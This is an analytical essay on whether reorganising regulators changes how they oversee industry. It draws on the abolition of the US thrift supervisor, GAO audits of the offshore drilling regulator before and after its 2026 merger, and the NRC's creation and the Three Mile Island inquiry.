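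Cause and effect are hard to separate in this research. Governments are more likely to reorganise a body that is already in trouble, so a poor culture may lead to frequent reform rather than result from it. A panel study, which follows the same organisations over time, can account for differences between them that never change, but it accounts less well for trouble that grows and then prompts the next reform. In surveys, managers who are tired of being reorganised may describe everything more gloomily, and their feelings about their autonomy are only indirect evidence of what inspectors do at a mine.

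Still, a regulator's reform history is useful for judging a single case. The US offshore drilling regulator, for example, had just been through two reorganisations by 2012, so anyone measuring its performance that year may mistake the effects of the disruption for a fault in the new structure.

### The abolition of the US thrift supervisor

American banking provides much stronger evidence that a reorganisation can change how a regulator behaves. In *The Death of a Regulator* (2017, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2024), Granja and Leuz studied what happened when Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The OTS supervised thrifts, which are savings banks that must put 65% of their assets into approved investments, mostly home mortgages. It had a reputation for leniency, and two of the largest banks it supervised, Washington Mutual and IndyMac, failed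 in the financial crisis. Official investigators found that the OTS had directed IndyMac to backdate an injection of capital so that the bank would still count as well capitalised.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American banking reform after the crisis, closed the office. On 21 July 2011, 649 federally chartered thrifts moved to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and 59 state-chartered thrifts moved to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Both agencies already supervised commercial banks.

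This makes an unusually good natural experiment. Every thrift had to move, whether healthy or close to failure. Commercial banks in the same towns kept their old supervisors, so Granja and Leuz could use them as a comparison group. Thrifts could still switch supervisors by changing charter, but only 88 of the 649 that went to the OCC did so over the next four years.

The basic calculation subtracts one change from another:

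effect = change at thrifts − change at commercial banks

With invented numbers, if recorded bad loans rose from 1.0% to 1.6% at thrifts and from 1.2% to 1.4% at commercial banks, the estimated effect would be 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 percentage points. The subtraction removes whatever happened to both groups, such as a weak economy. Granja and Leuz did this with a regression:

Y(i,t) = β·OTS(i)·Post(t) + θ·X(i,t) + γ(i) + δ(t) + ε(i,t)

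Y is the outcome for bank *i* in quarter *t*. OTS is 1 for a bank that the old office had supervised, and Post is 1 from the third quarter of 2011, so β is the extra change at the thrifts after the transfer. X covers the bank's size, capital and mix of loans. The term γ accounts for anything about a bank that stays the same over time, δ accounts for anything that affected all banks in a given quarter, and ε is what remains unexplained.

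The method works only if thrifts and commercial banks would have followed parallel trends had the office survived. This is open to some doubt, because mortgages were at the centre of the crisis and thrifts lent mainly on homes. Granja and Leuz therefore examined areas with large and small falls in house prices separately, and found the change in recorded losses in both. For their results on lending, they also compared thrifts with commercial banks of similar size and business. The two groups' trends did not differ significantly before 2011.

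| Outcome | Change at former OTS banks relative to commercial banks |
|---|---|
| Loans recorded as non-performing | Up 0.383 percentage points |
| Money set aside for loan losses | Up 0.018 percentage points |
| Loans written off | Up 0.026 percentage points |
| Chance of a formal enforcement action in a quarter | Up about 1 percentage point, from an average of 0.7% |
| Chance that an executive director leaves in a year | Up 5 percentage points, from an average of about 8% |
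| Use of formal credit-risk models | Up about 9 percentage points |
| New lending to small businesses | Up roughly 10% |

### How they could tell that supervision was stricter

Granja and Leuz read the first three rows as a sign of stricter supervision of the thrifts. As with recorded safety violations, the count could have risen because more borrowers were in difficulty or because the supervisor made banks acknowledge more of their bad loans.

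The timing suggests that thrifts had begun to report more of their existing problem loans. Before 2011 they had recorded fewer bad loans than comparable commercial banks, and their figures rose sharply as soon as the office closed. It is unlikely that thrifts' borrowers in particular all got into trouble in the same quarter that the supervisor changed. The rise was also larger in regions where the old office had been especially lenient. Some banks openly attributed the change to the new supervisors. SFS Financial, for example, reported that it had reduced the number of "pass" grades in its loan ratings to match their standards, which moved $67 million of loans into worse categories.

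These increases were between 20% and 30% of the average for each measure. But thrifts set aside extra money for losses only until about the start of 2013, when they were back in line with commercial banks. By then, the gap in recorded bad loans had also stopped growing. This pattern would fit new supervisors clearing a backlog. A stricter safety inspector would probably also find more faults at first, then fewer once operators had fixed the old ones. Someone who looked only at the third or fourth year might wrongly conclude that the inspector had become lenient.

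Granja and Leuz also examined the formal enforcement actions that American bank supervisors publish, which show oversight practice more directly than accounting ratios do. The OCC's and FDIC's actions against thrifts were longer than the old office's and more often required stress tests or risk models. In the formal agreements and orders, the researchers found more requests for borrower information, collateral checks, written records of exceptions to lending rules and better risk ratings. Many of these were new demands on banks that the old office had already disciplined, so the change did not come only from disciplining different banks.

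Few banks receive a formal order in any year, so orders may be weak evidence about other banks. Granja and Leuz also looked for wider changes among banks listed on the stock market, and found that thrifts replaced more directors after the transfer and were more likely to describe formal models of credit risk in their annual reports. In a 2013 poll they cite, most bankers from former OTS thrifts said the biggest change they had to make was strengthening their system of risk ratings.

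### What happened to lending

Granja and Leuz found that small-business lending by thrifts rose under strict supervision, by about 9% in their preferred estimate. Lending could have fallen instead, because a bank that admits to losses has less capital to lend against. Granja and Leuz used records of new small-business loans from 2005 to 2015, which banks with more than $1 billion in assets report by county. They compared thrifts with commercial banks in the same county and year, so a local boom could not explain the result. Leaving out the largest commercial banks, which had been reducing their lending to small firms, made little difference.

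Thrifts with above-average capital lent more after the transfer, while those with less capital cut their lending. The overall effect on lending was positive, probably because most thrifts that had survived the crisis had plenty of capital by 2011. The same transfer in the middle of the crisis might have caused a credit squeeze.

Granja and Leuz think the new supervisors forced thrifts to manage themselves better, which enabled them to lend to small firms that are hard to assess. The increase in this lending was concentrated in thrifts that had changed their directors or adopted risk models. Granja and Leuz, summarising an earlier version for an Oxford law blog, added that the increase was stronger at thrifts headquartered near a field office of their new supervisor. These thrifts probably received more attention. They also found that more businesses opened, and more closed, in counties with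 many former OTS banks. That would make sense if thrifts had stopped propping up old borrowers and begun lending to new ones.

Better management raised thrifts' running costs from about 3.7% of assets to more than 4.1%. By the end of 2015 the average thrift employed 40% more people than before the transfer, compared with 20% more at commercial banks. The additional income roughly covered the additional costs, and profitability did not change relative to commercial banks, which may be why thrifts hadn't made the changes on their own. Bad business loans jumped after the transfer and then fell back, and from 2015 to 2019 thrifts did about as well as commercial banks or slightly better. These results don't support the idea that thrifts sought risky borrowers to pay for the changes.

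### Doubts about the thrift study

Part of the increase in lending may reflect what the new examiners were used to. OCC examiners mostly dealt with commercial banks and may have been uneasy with a bank full of mortgages. Granja and Leuz compared local OCC offices and found that the rise in small-business lending was concentrated where the office had been overseeing banks with far more business lending than the nearby thrifts. Where the two were similar, the transfer did not increase lending. Thrifts with little capital were more common in those places, which accounts for some of the contrast, but a difference remained among well-capitalised thrifts. Adding the banks' mortgage lending to the regressions did not reduce the average effect, so Granja and Leuz concluded that a push away from mortgages could not explain the whole increase. I think the comparison of local offices suggests that examiners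 keep their habits when they take over different banks.

Dodd-Frank also made many other changes, including creating a new consumer protection agency and removing limits on opening branches in other states. Granja and Leuz accounted for these two changes and their result held. They could not separate the effects of new examiners, a new examination rulebook and new agency leadership, because the transfer brought all three on the same day. They also could not determine why the old office had been lenient. They suggest that it may have lacked skill or money, or been captured by the industry, and these problems would call for different remedies.

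The study also can't show whether the transfer prevented another failure like Washington Mutual's, which is the outcome that matters most for a safety regulator. It covers loan losses, management and lending instead. Granja and Leuz acknowledge that the long-run effects are unknown, including whether the financial system is better off with fewer supervisors.

### One bank, two supervisors

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014), another study of American banks, comes closer to isolating the supervisor's effect. It uses the fact that federal and state supervisors take turns examining state-chartered banks. According to Granja and Leuz, the law fixes the rotation in advance, so neither the bank nor the supervisor can choose the timing. The study found that differences in the supervisors' institutional design and incentives affected how they assessed banks and how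 the banks behaved.

This design compares each bank with itself. If many banks get worse ratings when a fixed schedule moves them from one agency's examiners to the other's, changes in the banks' condition are unlikely to explain the difference. The switches also do not coincide with a crisis or a new law. The drawback is that each supervisor soon hands the bank back, and a bank that expects a different examiner next time has less reason to replace its directors or buy new systems. The thrifts, by contrast, had been moved permanently.

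Together, the two studies are good evidence that the choice of agency affects how officials apply the rules. In the thrift case, the new supervisors' main change was to interpret existing rules on loan losses more strictly. But neither study tested the effect of renaming an agency or splitting it in two.

### From banks to mines and drilling rigs

The thrifts went to agencies that already had their own staff, training and examination methods, whereas many regulators created after industrial disasters start with the old regulator's inspectors and procedures. This difference is important but not absolute, because 674 OTS employees also moved to the OCC. The OCC trained them in its methods, and the two agencies had carried out joint examinations earlier in 2011 to prepare. So the old staff did not prevent supervision from becoming stricter. Perhaps they changed because they had joined an organisation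 with firm habits, which a new agency staffed almost entirely from the old one would not have.

On that reading, the thrift study gives little reason to expect stricter building control from the British transfer, which kept the same staff. It is more relevant to a government considering handing a failed regulator's work to an established one.

Even then, much depends on which regulator takes over. The OCC already knew banking when it took on the thrifts. New Zealand's mines inspectorate also moved into an established organisation, and its decline there suggests that such a move can weaken oversight if the receiving body doesn't understand the hazard or won't pay for people who do. The United States had several competent banking supervisors to choose from, but few countries have a second regulator that could oversee deep-water drilling.

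Banks are also easier to study. Granja and Leuz had quarterly accounts for hundreds of thrifts and could compare them with thousands of commercial banks.

A country may have only a handful of nuclear operators or offshore drillers, all under the same regulator. A hidden bad loan is usually discovered when the borrower stops paying, but a faulty valve can go unnoticed for years if nothing tests it. The finding about capital may apply to safety regulation in some form, since a mining company that is short of money could respond to strict inspection by closing a pit, or by saving on maintenance that inspectors don't check. The banking data don't show which is more likely.

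The method of reading enforcement orders would transfer to safety regulators more easily than the results would. These regulators issue notices listing what operators must fix. Researchers could compare the notices one company received before and after a reorganisation to see whether the new agency orders different fixes, such as redesigning a well instead of replacing a missing handrail. This would require no accident data or comparison country, but it would not show whether the new structure or a new director was responsible for any difference.

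## The US offshore drilling regulator and its auditors

Since 2010 the US Interior Department has renamed, split and reunited its offshore drilling regulator, and GAO has audited the results several times. The audits have unusually detailed information about what a new safety bureau did with its manuals, staff and money, but far less about whether its inspectors became stricter.

### From one agency to three, and back to two

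The Department of the Interior created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 after congressional hearings on inefficiency in offshore operations, according to *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the department's 2026 order that reunited two of the MMS's successors. The MMS leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue and regulated drilling safety. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that MMS employees had accepted gifts, steered contracts to favoured clients, and used drugs and had sex with staff of the companies they regulated, according to the news agency AP. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 people, and the well leaked nearly 5 million barrels of oil over the next three months.

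| Date | What the department did |
|---|---|
| June 2010 | Renamed the MMS the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE) |
| 2010 | Gave revenue collection to a new Office of Natural Resources Revenue |
| October 2011 | Split BOEMRE into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), for leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), for safety |
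| July 2026 | Ordered the merger of BOEM and BSEE into the Marine Minerals Administration |

The BOEMRE period is the closest this case comes to renaming alone, but other things changed too. Within weeks of the new name, the bureau also had a new director and a new Investigations and Review Unit, which looked into misconduct by bureau staff and companies. The bureau was also already losing its revenue collection role. So if inspectors behaved differently in 2011 than in 2009, there would be no good reason to attribute that to the new name.

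GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) describes what BSEE, the safety bureau, could do after the split. It reviews drilling permits, inspects rigs and platforms, and writes technical standards. An inspector who finds a violation can issue a warning, which usually gives the company 14 days to fix it, or can shut down one piece of equipment or the whole facility. The bureau can also fine a company, order an audit of its safety management or put it on a performance improvement plan. For the heaviest sanction, disqualifying a company as an operator, BSEE must persuade BOEM, the leasing bureau.

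### Old manuals in a new bureau

GAO's 2016 audit judged an internal restructuring that the safety bureau began in October 2013 because it recognised that its investigations, environmental work and enforcement still had problems. The audit's full title refers to a "restructuring" that had not addressed long-standing deficiencies, which a reader could easily mistake for the 2011 split.

The investigators were still working from documents that predated the disaster, including a 2003 departmental manual, a 2009 MMS policy and a 2010 MMS handbook. Official inquiries in 2010 had criticised this guidance for lacking detailed requirements for planning an investigation, gathering evidence and checking quality. District officials had broad discretion over how far to investigate many types of incident, so practice varied between offices. The bureau wanted to scrutinise minor incidents more closely,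 but headquarters and the regions could not agree on the thresholds. A new policy due in summer 2015 was delayed to 2016.

One function, the analysis of accidents, had disappeared altogether. In 2009 the department set up an Accident Investigation Board to analyse incidents and spot trends, but bureau officials said it produced no reports and stopped operating after Deepwater Horizon. Managers at the time thought it enough to collect and archive incident reports. Six years later, official policy still assigned accident analysis to the defunct board. This is a clear example of the gap Meyer and Rowan described between an organisation's formal structure and its daily work.

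The Investigations and Review Unit was a real addition, but GAO could not tell whether it had helped. The unit listed its cases in a spreadsheet as "open" or "closed", while individual investigators kept the evidence in paper files. Its rules let its chief choose the members of major investigations, but older manuals, also still in force, gave that power to regional directors. Officials said the unit had taken part in five major investigations since August 2013, all of which had overrun the eight-month target. Many of its investigators came from law enforcement, and oil companies had come to see it as a criminal investigation unit. An internal review in 2013 warned that companies might consult lawyers before answering questions. That could make it harder to learn why an accident happened, even if it also made companies more careful.

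Environmental oversight changed more, but the safety bureau later reversed part of the change. Inquiries after the spill suggested that the old agency may have favored development at the expense of the environment. In response, the bureau set up an environmental division in 2011 whose field staff reported to headquarters rather than to regional directors, who also ran offshore operations. In February 2015, the deputy director issued a memorandum reversing this reporting arrangement. GAO found no analysis supporting the decision in the bureau's planning documents, and the head of the division told the auditors that he did not know the reason for it. Interior replied that reporting to headquarters had made some problems slower to resolve, but gave GAO no evidence of this.

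The division was also understaffed in the Gulf of Mexico, where 8 of its 22 funded posts were vacant at the end of the 2014 financial year because the deputy director had not authorised hiring. The Gulf office checked less than a third of the environmental paperwork in its remit, though it had aimed to check all of it. Its target for verifying facilities, including by visiting them, was 10%, and it verified less than 1%.

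The bureau had no written criteria for enforcement to guide the choice between a warning, a fine and its stronger sanctions, and officials said similar violations could get different treatment in different offices. It had put only two companies on performance improvement plans since 2012. Its enforcement staff told GAO that without criteria they could struggle to get managers to approve such plans. The bureau had announced a new regulation in February 2012 to strengthen its investigations and enforcement, but by May 2013 its managers had decided other rules were more important. It also paid a consultant to assess its enforcement and then draft new tools, but did not adopt the tools.

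This is good evidence that a government can break up an agency and leave much of its routine intact. The safety bureau still took enforcement action while using the old manuals. After a platform explosion killed three workers in November 2012, it investigated and cited four companies for 40 violations. GAO did not say whether the MMS would have done less.

### The failed pilot and the High-Risk List

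The safety bureau also tried to change which facilities it inspected. In 2012 it began work on a programme, in addition to its annual inspections, that would choose facilities by the risk they posed. Frank Rusco, the GAO director responsible for the audits, described the effort to Congress in *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight* (Rusco, 2017). Argonne National Laboratory, a government research centre, built a model to rank the risks. Officials in the Gulf with experience of risk-based inspections did not hear about important parts of the programme until those parts were well under way, and had little chance to comment. The bureau had planned trials for the 2014 financial year but did not run them until 2015. The trials went badly, and the bureau scaled back its plans.

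The split may have contributed to this failure. Bureau officials told GAO that poor communication had caused a lack of trust between headquarters and the regions. They added that the reorganisation had created the Washington headquarters, so few of its staff had existing relationships with people in the long-established regional offices. This disruption is consistent with studies of repeated reform, though the new headquarters could have avoided some of it by asking experienced inspectors for advice.

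Headquarters also had trouble measuring its own performance. It began efforts to develop performance measures in 2014, 2015 and 2016. It abandoned the first. The second produced 12 measures, but headquarters did not use them, partly because it lacked the data. By December 2016 the third had produced a report discussing 17 measures. More than five years after the split, the bureau still had no working set of measures to show whether its programmes were reducing the risk of accidents.

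In February 2017 GAO added the restructuring of offshore oversight to its High-Risk List, which covers government programmes it considers especially vulnerable to mismanagement or in need of broad reform. Interior's management of oil and gas had been on the list since 2011. To get off it, an agency has to satisfy GAO on five criteria: leadership commitment, capacity, an action plan, monitoring and demonstrated progress. Rusco thought the safety bureau's leaders had failed on leadership commitment.

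GAO later found that the department had met the criteria for the restructuring, so the 2016 and 2017 findings do not describe the bureau in its last years. They do suggest that the reform took much longer than the reorganisation. Interior created the new bureau within 18 months of the disaster, but it still lacked basic procedures more than four years later.

Even after the restructuring was approved, GAO found in 2024 that the bureau was weak at enforcing deadlines for decommissioning, which means plugging old wells and removing disused platforms. Companies can save money by putting this work off, so they have little reason to meet a deadline unless they expect a penalty. An agency can evidently have an action plan and committed leaders and still be reluctant to make a company spend money.

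### How GAO audits work and what they miss

For the 2016 audit, GAO's staff spent about a year reading the safety bureau's policies, plans and contracts. They interviewed its leaders, officials in its Gulf, Pacific and Alaska regions, and people at other agencies that work offshore. They also spoke to an oil industry association and an industry safety body, but treated their views only as illustrations. They compared their findings with the bureau's own rules and plans, the recommendations of the 2010 inquiries, and the federal government's general standards for internal control.

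This method works well for checking whether a promised policy exists or who reports to whom. The auditors could ask for a document, and sometimes the bureau could not produce it. For instance, the bureau said it was using a new procedure for performance improvement plans but provided no record of having done so. An auditor's request can also change what an agency does. The bureau had not reviewed its maximum fine since 2010, and its deputy director ordered a review in June 2015, the same month GAO asked to see the last review.

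A missing document is a less reliable sign of bad inspection. Officials said that experienced employees knew many environmental practices that weren't written in any manual. That is risky because the bureau loses that knowledge when they leave, but their work may have been good in the meantime. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a bureau that writes the manual will satisfy the auditors even if nobody on a platform reads it.

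The 2016 GAO audit also did not track inspection, citation or accident rates from the MMS years into the new bureau, or compare the bureau with an offshore regulator that had not been split. Its findings can show that a problem outlasted the split, but not what the split achieved where it worked, or whether a unified agency would have fixed the same problems sooner.

### Before and after, in numbers

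A proper comparison would need yearly counts of inspectors, inspections, citations and fines from about 2005, along with the number of wells and structures. Neither the GAO reports nor Interior's 2026 order provides such a series. The best long-term figures are for the maximum fine, which GAO traces from its origin in 1978.

| Year | Maximum daily fine per violation | Who set or reviewed it |
|---|---|---|
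| 1978 | $10,000 | Congress |
| 1990 | $20,000 | Congress |
| 1997 | $25,000 | MMS |
| 2003 | $30,000 | MMS |
| 2007 | $35,000 | MMS |
| 2011 | $40,000 | BOEMRE |
| 2015 | $40,000 | BSEE, after a review |

The 14% rise in the maximum fine between 2009 and 2012 came from a 2011 adjustment for inflation, not from the reform. The increase was the same size as the three before it and was made under a power that Congress had granted in 1990. The law requires a review every three years. The MMS carried out one in 2009 and BOEMRE another in 2010, but the new safety bureau was less punctual in this duty and let nearly five years pass before the next. The delay probably made no difference to the limit, because the government's lawyers found that inflation had not been high enough to justify another $5,000.

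GAO also gives budget figures for environmental compliance, but only for the period after the split. The writer calculated the final column below by adding the money left over from the previous year ($2.8 million at the start of 2013) to the new appropriation and subtracting what remained at the end of the year. This assumes that the unspent totals include everything carried forward.

| Financial year | New money | Unspent at year end | Implied spending |
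|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $3.9 million | $3.8 million | $2.9 million |
| 2014 | $8.3 million | $5.5 million | $6.6 million |
| 2015 | $8.3 million | $7.1 million | $6.7 million |

To its credit, the bureau more than doubled its spending on environmental compliance. Yet 9 of the division's 30 posts were still vacant in November 2015, and the bureau had more than $7 million unspent at the end of that year. Congress had provided the funds, but the bureau's leaders chose not to hire.

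In the most recent figures, from 2025, shortly before the merger, the department counted about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures and about 20 of wind facilities. That is an average of about nine inspections for each of the nearly 1,300 offshore structures.

According to Saving Seafood (2026), a fishing industry news site, the two bureaus' combined workforce fell from 1,500 under President Biden to about 1,000 in 2026, and a proposal would cut it to 874, 42% below the Biden-era level. These totals include leasing staff and scientists, so they don't show how many inspectors have left.

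### The drilling halt and the new rules

The split was one of several changes after the spill. The department halted deepwater drilling in May 2010 and lifted the ban in October, a year before the split took effect. Comparing 2009 with late 2010 would therefore mainly measure the halt, and comparing early 2011 with 2012 would reflect the industry's return to work.

New technical rules are an even more serious rival explanation for any improvement in safety. One required companies to run a Safety and Environmental Management System, a programme for identifying and controlling hazards throughout a facility's life. Others covered well control and blowout preventers, the valves that seal a well in an emergency. These rules changed what companies had to do, and a single agency could have enforced them.

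The dates help to separate the changes.

| Change | When | Did it need the split? |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to deepwater drilling | May to October 2010 | No |
| Investigations and Review Unit | June 2010 | No, it began in the undivided bureau |
| Safety management rule | October 2010 | No, BOEMRE issued it |
| Higher maximum fine | August 2011 | No, it followed inflation |
| Environmental field staff report to headquarters | 2011 | No, though it arrived with the split, and BSEE reversed it in 2015 |
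| Well control rule | 2016 | Uncertain, because BSEE wrote it |

Most of the measures that clearly tightened oversight came before the split or did not depend on it. The 2016 well control rule is the most likely to have resulted from the new structure, since a bureau with no leases to sell may have been more willing to write it. But the spill had also changed what politicians would accept. If the MMS had survived, it might have adopted the safety-case rule after 2010, even though opponents had blocked it earlier.

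### Did conflicting missions cause the failure?

Carrigan studied the MMS in detail and doubted the usual explanation that it neglected safety because it also collected revenue. The agency had long kept the two jobs in separate divisions with their own staff and offices, and the misconduct that the inspector general exposed in 2008 was centred on the revenue side. Carrigan also argued that the agency favoured production because presidents, Congress and much of the public wanted more domestic oil, and that a separate safety agency would have faced the same pressure. The department had combined these functions in 1982 because it had coordinated them badly when they were separate, so breaking up the agency could bring back that problem.

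The argument is strong on revenue but weaker on leasing. According to GAO, some environmental staff told the department's own Safety Oversight Board in 2010 that several managers had changed or played down findings of environmental harm to speed up development, and that managers believed an environmental assessment should always end in permission to go ahead. If they were right, there was a conflict within the offshore side of the agency, and the separation from revenue did nothing to prevent it. This evidence is only what some employees told investigators, and the board concluded only that the emphasis on development might have come at the environment's expense.

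If those employees were right, the 2011 split was an odd way to divide the work. It kept environmental reviews of proposed drilling in the leasing bureau, while the safety bureau was to check that companies kept to the conditions afterwards. The employees who had complained of pressure to approve projects would therefore have stayed in the same organisation as the people who wanted the projects approved.

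Political pressure is also an incomplete explanation. Even if everyone in Washington wants more oil, the regulator's structure can affect how much of that pressure reaches an inspector. A safety director whose superior also has leasing targets to meet may find it harder to delay a project than one who runs a separate bureau. Carrigan's evidence makes it unlikely that revenue collection corrupted rig inspections, but it does not settle whether leasing did. The division between BOEM and BSEE could address only the leasing conflict.

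### What the 2026 order did

The department announced the merger in April 2026. On 10 July Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order creating the Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The order took effect immediately and gave the new agency all the functions, staff, powers and responsibilities of the leasing and safety bureaus. Existing regulations stayed in force. Revenue collection remained in its own office, so the merger undid only half of the separation that followed Deepwater Horizon.

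Burgum did not need a new law to merge the two bureaus, because an earlier Interior Secretary had created them through Secretary's Order 3299. Congress did not create them, although Jared Huffman, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, referred in a statement to independent safety oversight that "Congress established after Deepwater Horizon". A later secretary could likewise revoke the merger.

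The merger is still under way. According to Mondaq's legal summary, *Establishment Of The Marine Minerals Administration*, the two bureaus keep the authority to operate during the transition. The agency's director has until April 2027 to settle its structure, including "clear internal lines of authority" for safety and environmental enforcement, and must report by July 2027 on steps to expand and modernise inspections. Until the director settles that structure, it is unclear whether inspectors will answer to someone who also sells leases. The agency could keep a strong internal barrier between inspection and leasing, but the safety bureau's environmental staff lost a similar protection in 2015 through a single memorandum.

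The agency's first acting director, Matthew Giacona, was also acting director of the leasing bureau. In August, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (Patteson, 2026) reported that he was about to join Halliburton, which had cemented the Deepwater Horizon well. Mike Olsen succeeded him, also in an acting role. The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Sets Date for First Seabed Mining Lease Auction* quotes Olsen on the strategic value of seabed minerals. Giacona's move will strengthen suspicions that the agency is close to the industry, but it isn't evidence about how inspectors treated any company.

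Under its new name, the agency held its first seabed mining lease sale in November, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Auctions Deep Sea Mining Areas at 20 Cents Per Acre* (2026). It also proposed changes to the 2016 safety rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. These include changes to the rules on monitoring blowout preventers, equipment for containing a spill and the availability of a relief rig, according to gCaptain's *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*. Companies would no longer have to submit a separate plan for their combined Arctic operations and would instead put the main information in their exploration plans.

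On its web page *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*, the Department of the Interior promises "No Regulatory Rollbacks". The Arctic proposal seems to conflict with this promise, but the promise concerns the transition, and the merger order did leave every rule in place. The department says the proposal supports a presidential order on Alaskan resources, but also links it to the merger. The president could have given the old safety bureau the same instruction, so anyone who blames the merger for weaker Arctic rules would have to show that a separate bureau would have refused, delayed or softened the proposal.

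### The arguments over the merger

The Department of the Interior defends the merger mainly on efficiency, arguing that two bureaus meant two sets of executives, computer systems and support staff for organisations that already shared regional locations in New Orleans, Camarillo and Anchorage. When the department announced the plan, Burgum promised "clearer coordination" and better integrated oversight. The department also told AP that the change would speed up drilling permits. Erik Milito, president of the National Ocean Industries Association, which represents offshore companies, said in Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM* that having two overlapping agencies administer one law can lead to inconsistencies and delays.

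GAO's work partly supports this argument. The safety bureau could not disqualify a dangerous operator without the leasing bureau's agreement. An attempt to update agreements with the Environmental Protection Agency on water pollution also failed, and some officials said this was because the draft did not describe the leasing bureau's responsibilities well enough. A single director could in principle deal with both problems. But most of the problems GAO found were within the safety bureau, either between headquarters and the regions or in conflicting manuals. A merger with the leasing bureau would not fix those, and another change of headquarters could make them worse.

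The department also says that reviews of Deepwater Horizon traced the root causes mainly to company failures, not to how the MMS was organised. But a company can cause a blowout that a better regulator would have prevented, and the 2010 inquiries that GAO cites found serious faults in the regulator. In the order, the department cites the strengthened safety rules as another reason why a separate safety bureau is no longer necessary, but that argument weakens each time it proposes to relax one of those rules.

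Critics say that the merger puts safety under people whose main interest is leasing. Democratic lawmakers wrote to GAO in July asking it to investigate, and *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) quotes their concern about "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety. NRDC, an environmental group, predicts in *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* that the industry will capture the regulator again, and points to the weakening of the Well Control Rule. Miyoko Sakashita of the Center for Biological Diversity told AP that the merger would fast-track risky projects. Stevenson reported that some of the people who investigated the regulator after the spill also warned of trouble.

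The critics' case is weaker because no one has shown that the split made inspections stricter. GAO's early audits are also a problem for them, because the safety bureau lacked enforcement criteria and left posts vacant while the firewall was in place. But the firewall may have mattered little when there was little pressure to weaken it, and it could matter more now. Schuler (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, notes that a recent law requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska's Cook Inlet. The multitask model implies that this makes a separate safety bureau more valuable if leasing and safety compete. As recently as 2023, the department moved offshore wind safety from the leasing bureau to the safety bureau, and officials spoke of the importance of independent enforcement.

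The merger's effect will be hard to judge because it coincides with staff cuts, more leasing and a new seabed mining industry. Any of these might explain a fall in inspections by 2028. An effect of the merger itself is most likely to appear in records of decisions where leasing and safety conflict, such as whether to shut down a producing platform or disqualify a company that wants to bid for new leases. Researchers could compare how often inspectors recommended such steps before and after July 2026, and how often their superiors overruled them. They would need to secure the earlier records before the two bureaus merge their computer systems.

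## Nuclear regulators separated from promotion in the United States and Japan

In 1975 the United States took nuclear safety regulation away from an organisation that also promoted the industry, and Japan did the same in 2012. Both new regulators have made licensing decisions that anyone can count and date, and outside experts have examined both, so there is more evidence about how they oversee the industry than there is for offshore drilling.

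### The end of the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made America's nuclear weapons. A 1954 law also required it to encourage private companies to build reactors and to protect the public from the reactors' hazards. In its official history, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes these two roles as "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". The AEC put its military and promotional duties first, which gradually undermined public confidence in its safety programme.

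The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 divided the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection, while a new energy research agency took over weapons and reactor development. The split followed public distrust rather than a disaster, so companies and officials were not already becoming more careful because of a recent accident. But the NRC began with much the same people, because it took in the AEC's regulatory staff, who had worked under their own director since the early 1960s.

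### What the Kemeny Commission found in 1979

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Jimmy Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny. It had a broad mandate to investigate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which was then four years old.

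*The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, an overview chapter on the agency, reports that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced how the NRC regulated, and that key officials below the top still held it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island quotes in its findings a sitting NRC commissioner who thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

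The most specific evidence concerned licensing. A plant could get an operating licence while several safety questions remained open. The damaged reactor still had such questions open at the time of the accident, 13 months after it was licensed, and two NRC offices shared responsibility for it. Staff could also label a problem "generic" if it affected many plants, and then no single plant had to solve it before opening. The inquiry thought this label could be a convenient way to postpone a difficult decision. It also saw the AEC's old attitude in the NRC's reluctance to apply new standards to plants already licensed. All these habits spared companies delay or expense, as one would expect from an agency that still wanted the industry to grow.

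Inspection was weak too. Inspectors often failed to make independent evaluations and relied heavily on companies' own records. Their manual was so long that many did not understand what they were supposed to do, and some had trouble getting their superiors to focus on serious safety issues. The law allowed only limited fines, and the inspection branch made little use of them.

Some of the other faults had little to do with promotion, and a regulator with no sympathy for the industry could have made the same mistakes. The NRC required applicants to analyse accidents in which one system failed, but not those in which two failed independently, as happened at Three Mile Island. It also concentrated on equipment and neglected operator training. The inquiry didn't compare the NRC with the AEC, so the NRC may have been stricter than the AEC and still have deserved the criticism. But four years of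 legal separation had evidently not removed the old attitudes.

Kemeny's inquiry recommended a "total restructuring" of the NRC, with a single administrator from outside replacing the five commissioners. The 1975 split had not fixed the agency's problems, but it had brought in few new people, and the inquiry put its hopes mainly in "new blood".

### Stricter oversight from the same agency

Carter kept the NRC and its five commissioners. Many of the changes that the inquiry wanted came anyway.

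| Weakness in 1979 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Too little attention to operators | The NRC required more training and a technical adviser on each shift |
| No systematic study of incidents across plants | The NRC set up an office to do this |
| Inspectors relied on companies' records | The NRC placed at least two resident inspectors at each plant |
| Small fines | In 1980 Congress raised the maximum for a violation from $5,000 to $100,000 |
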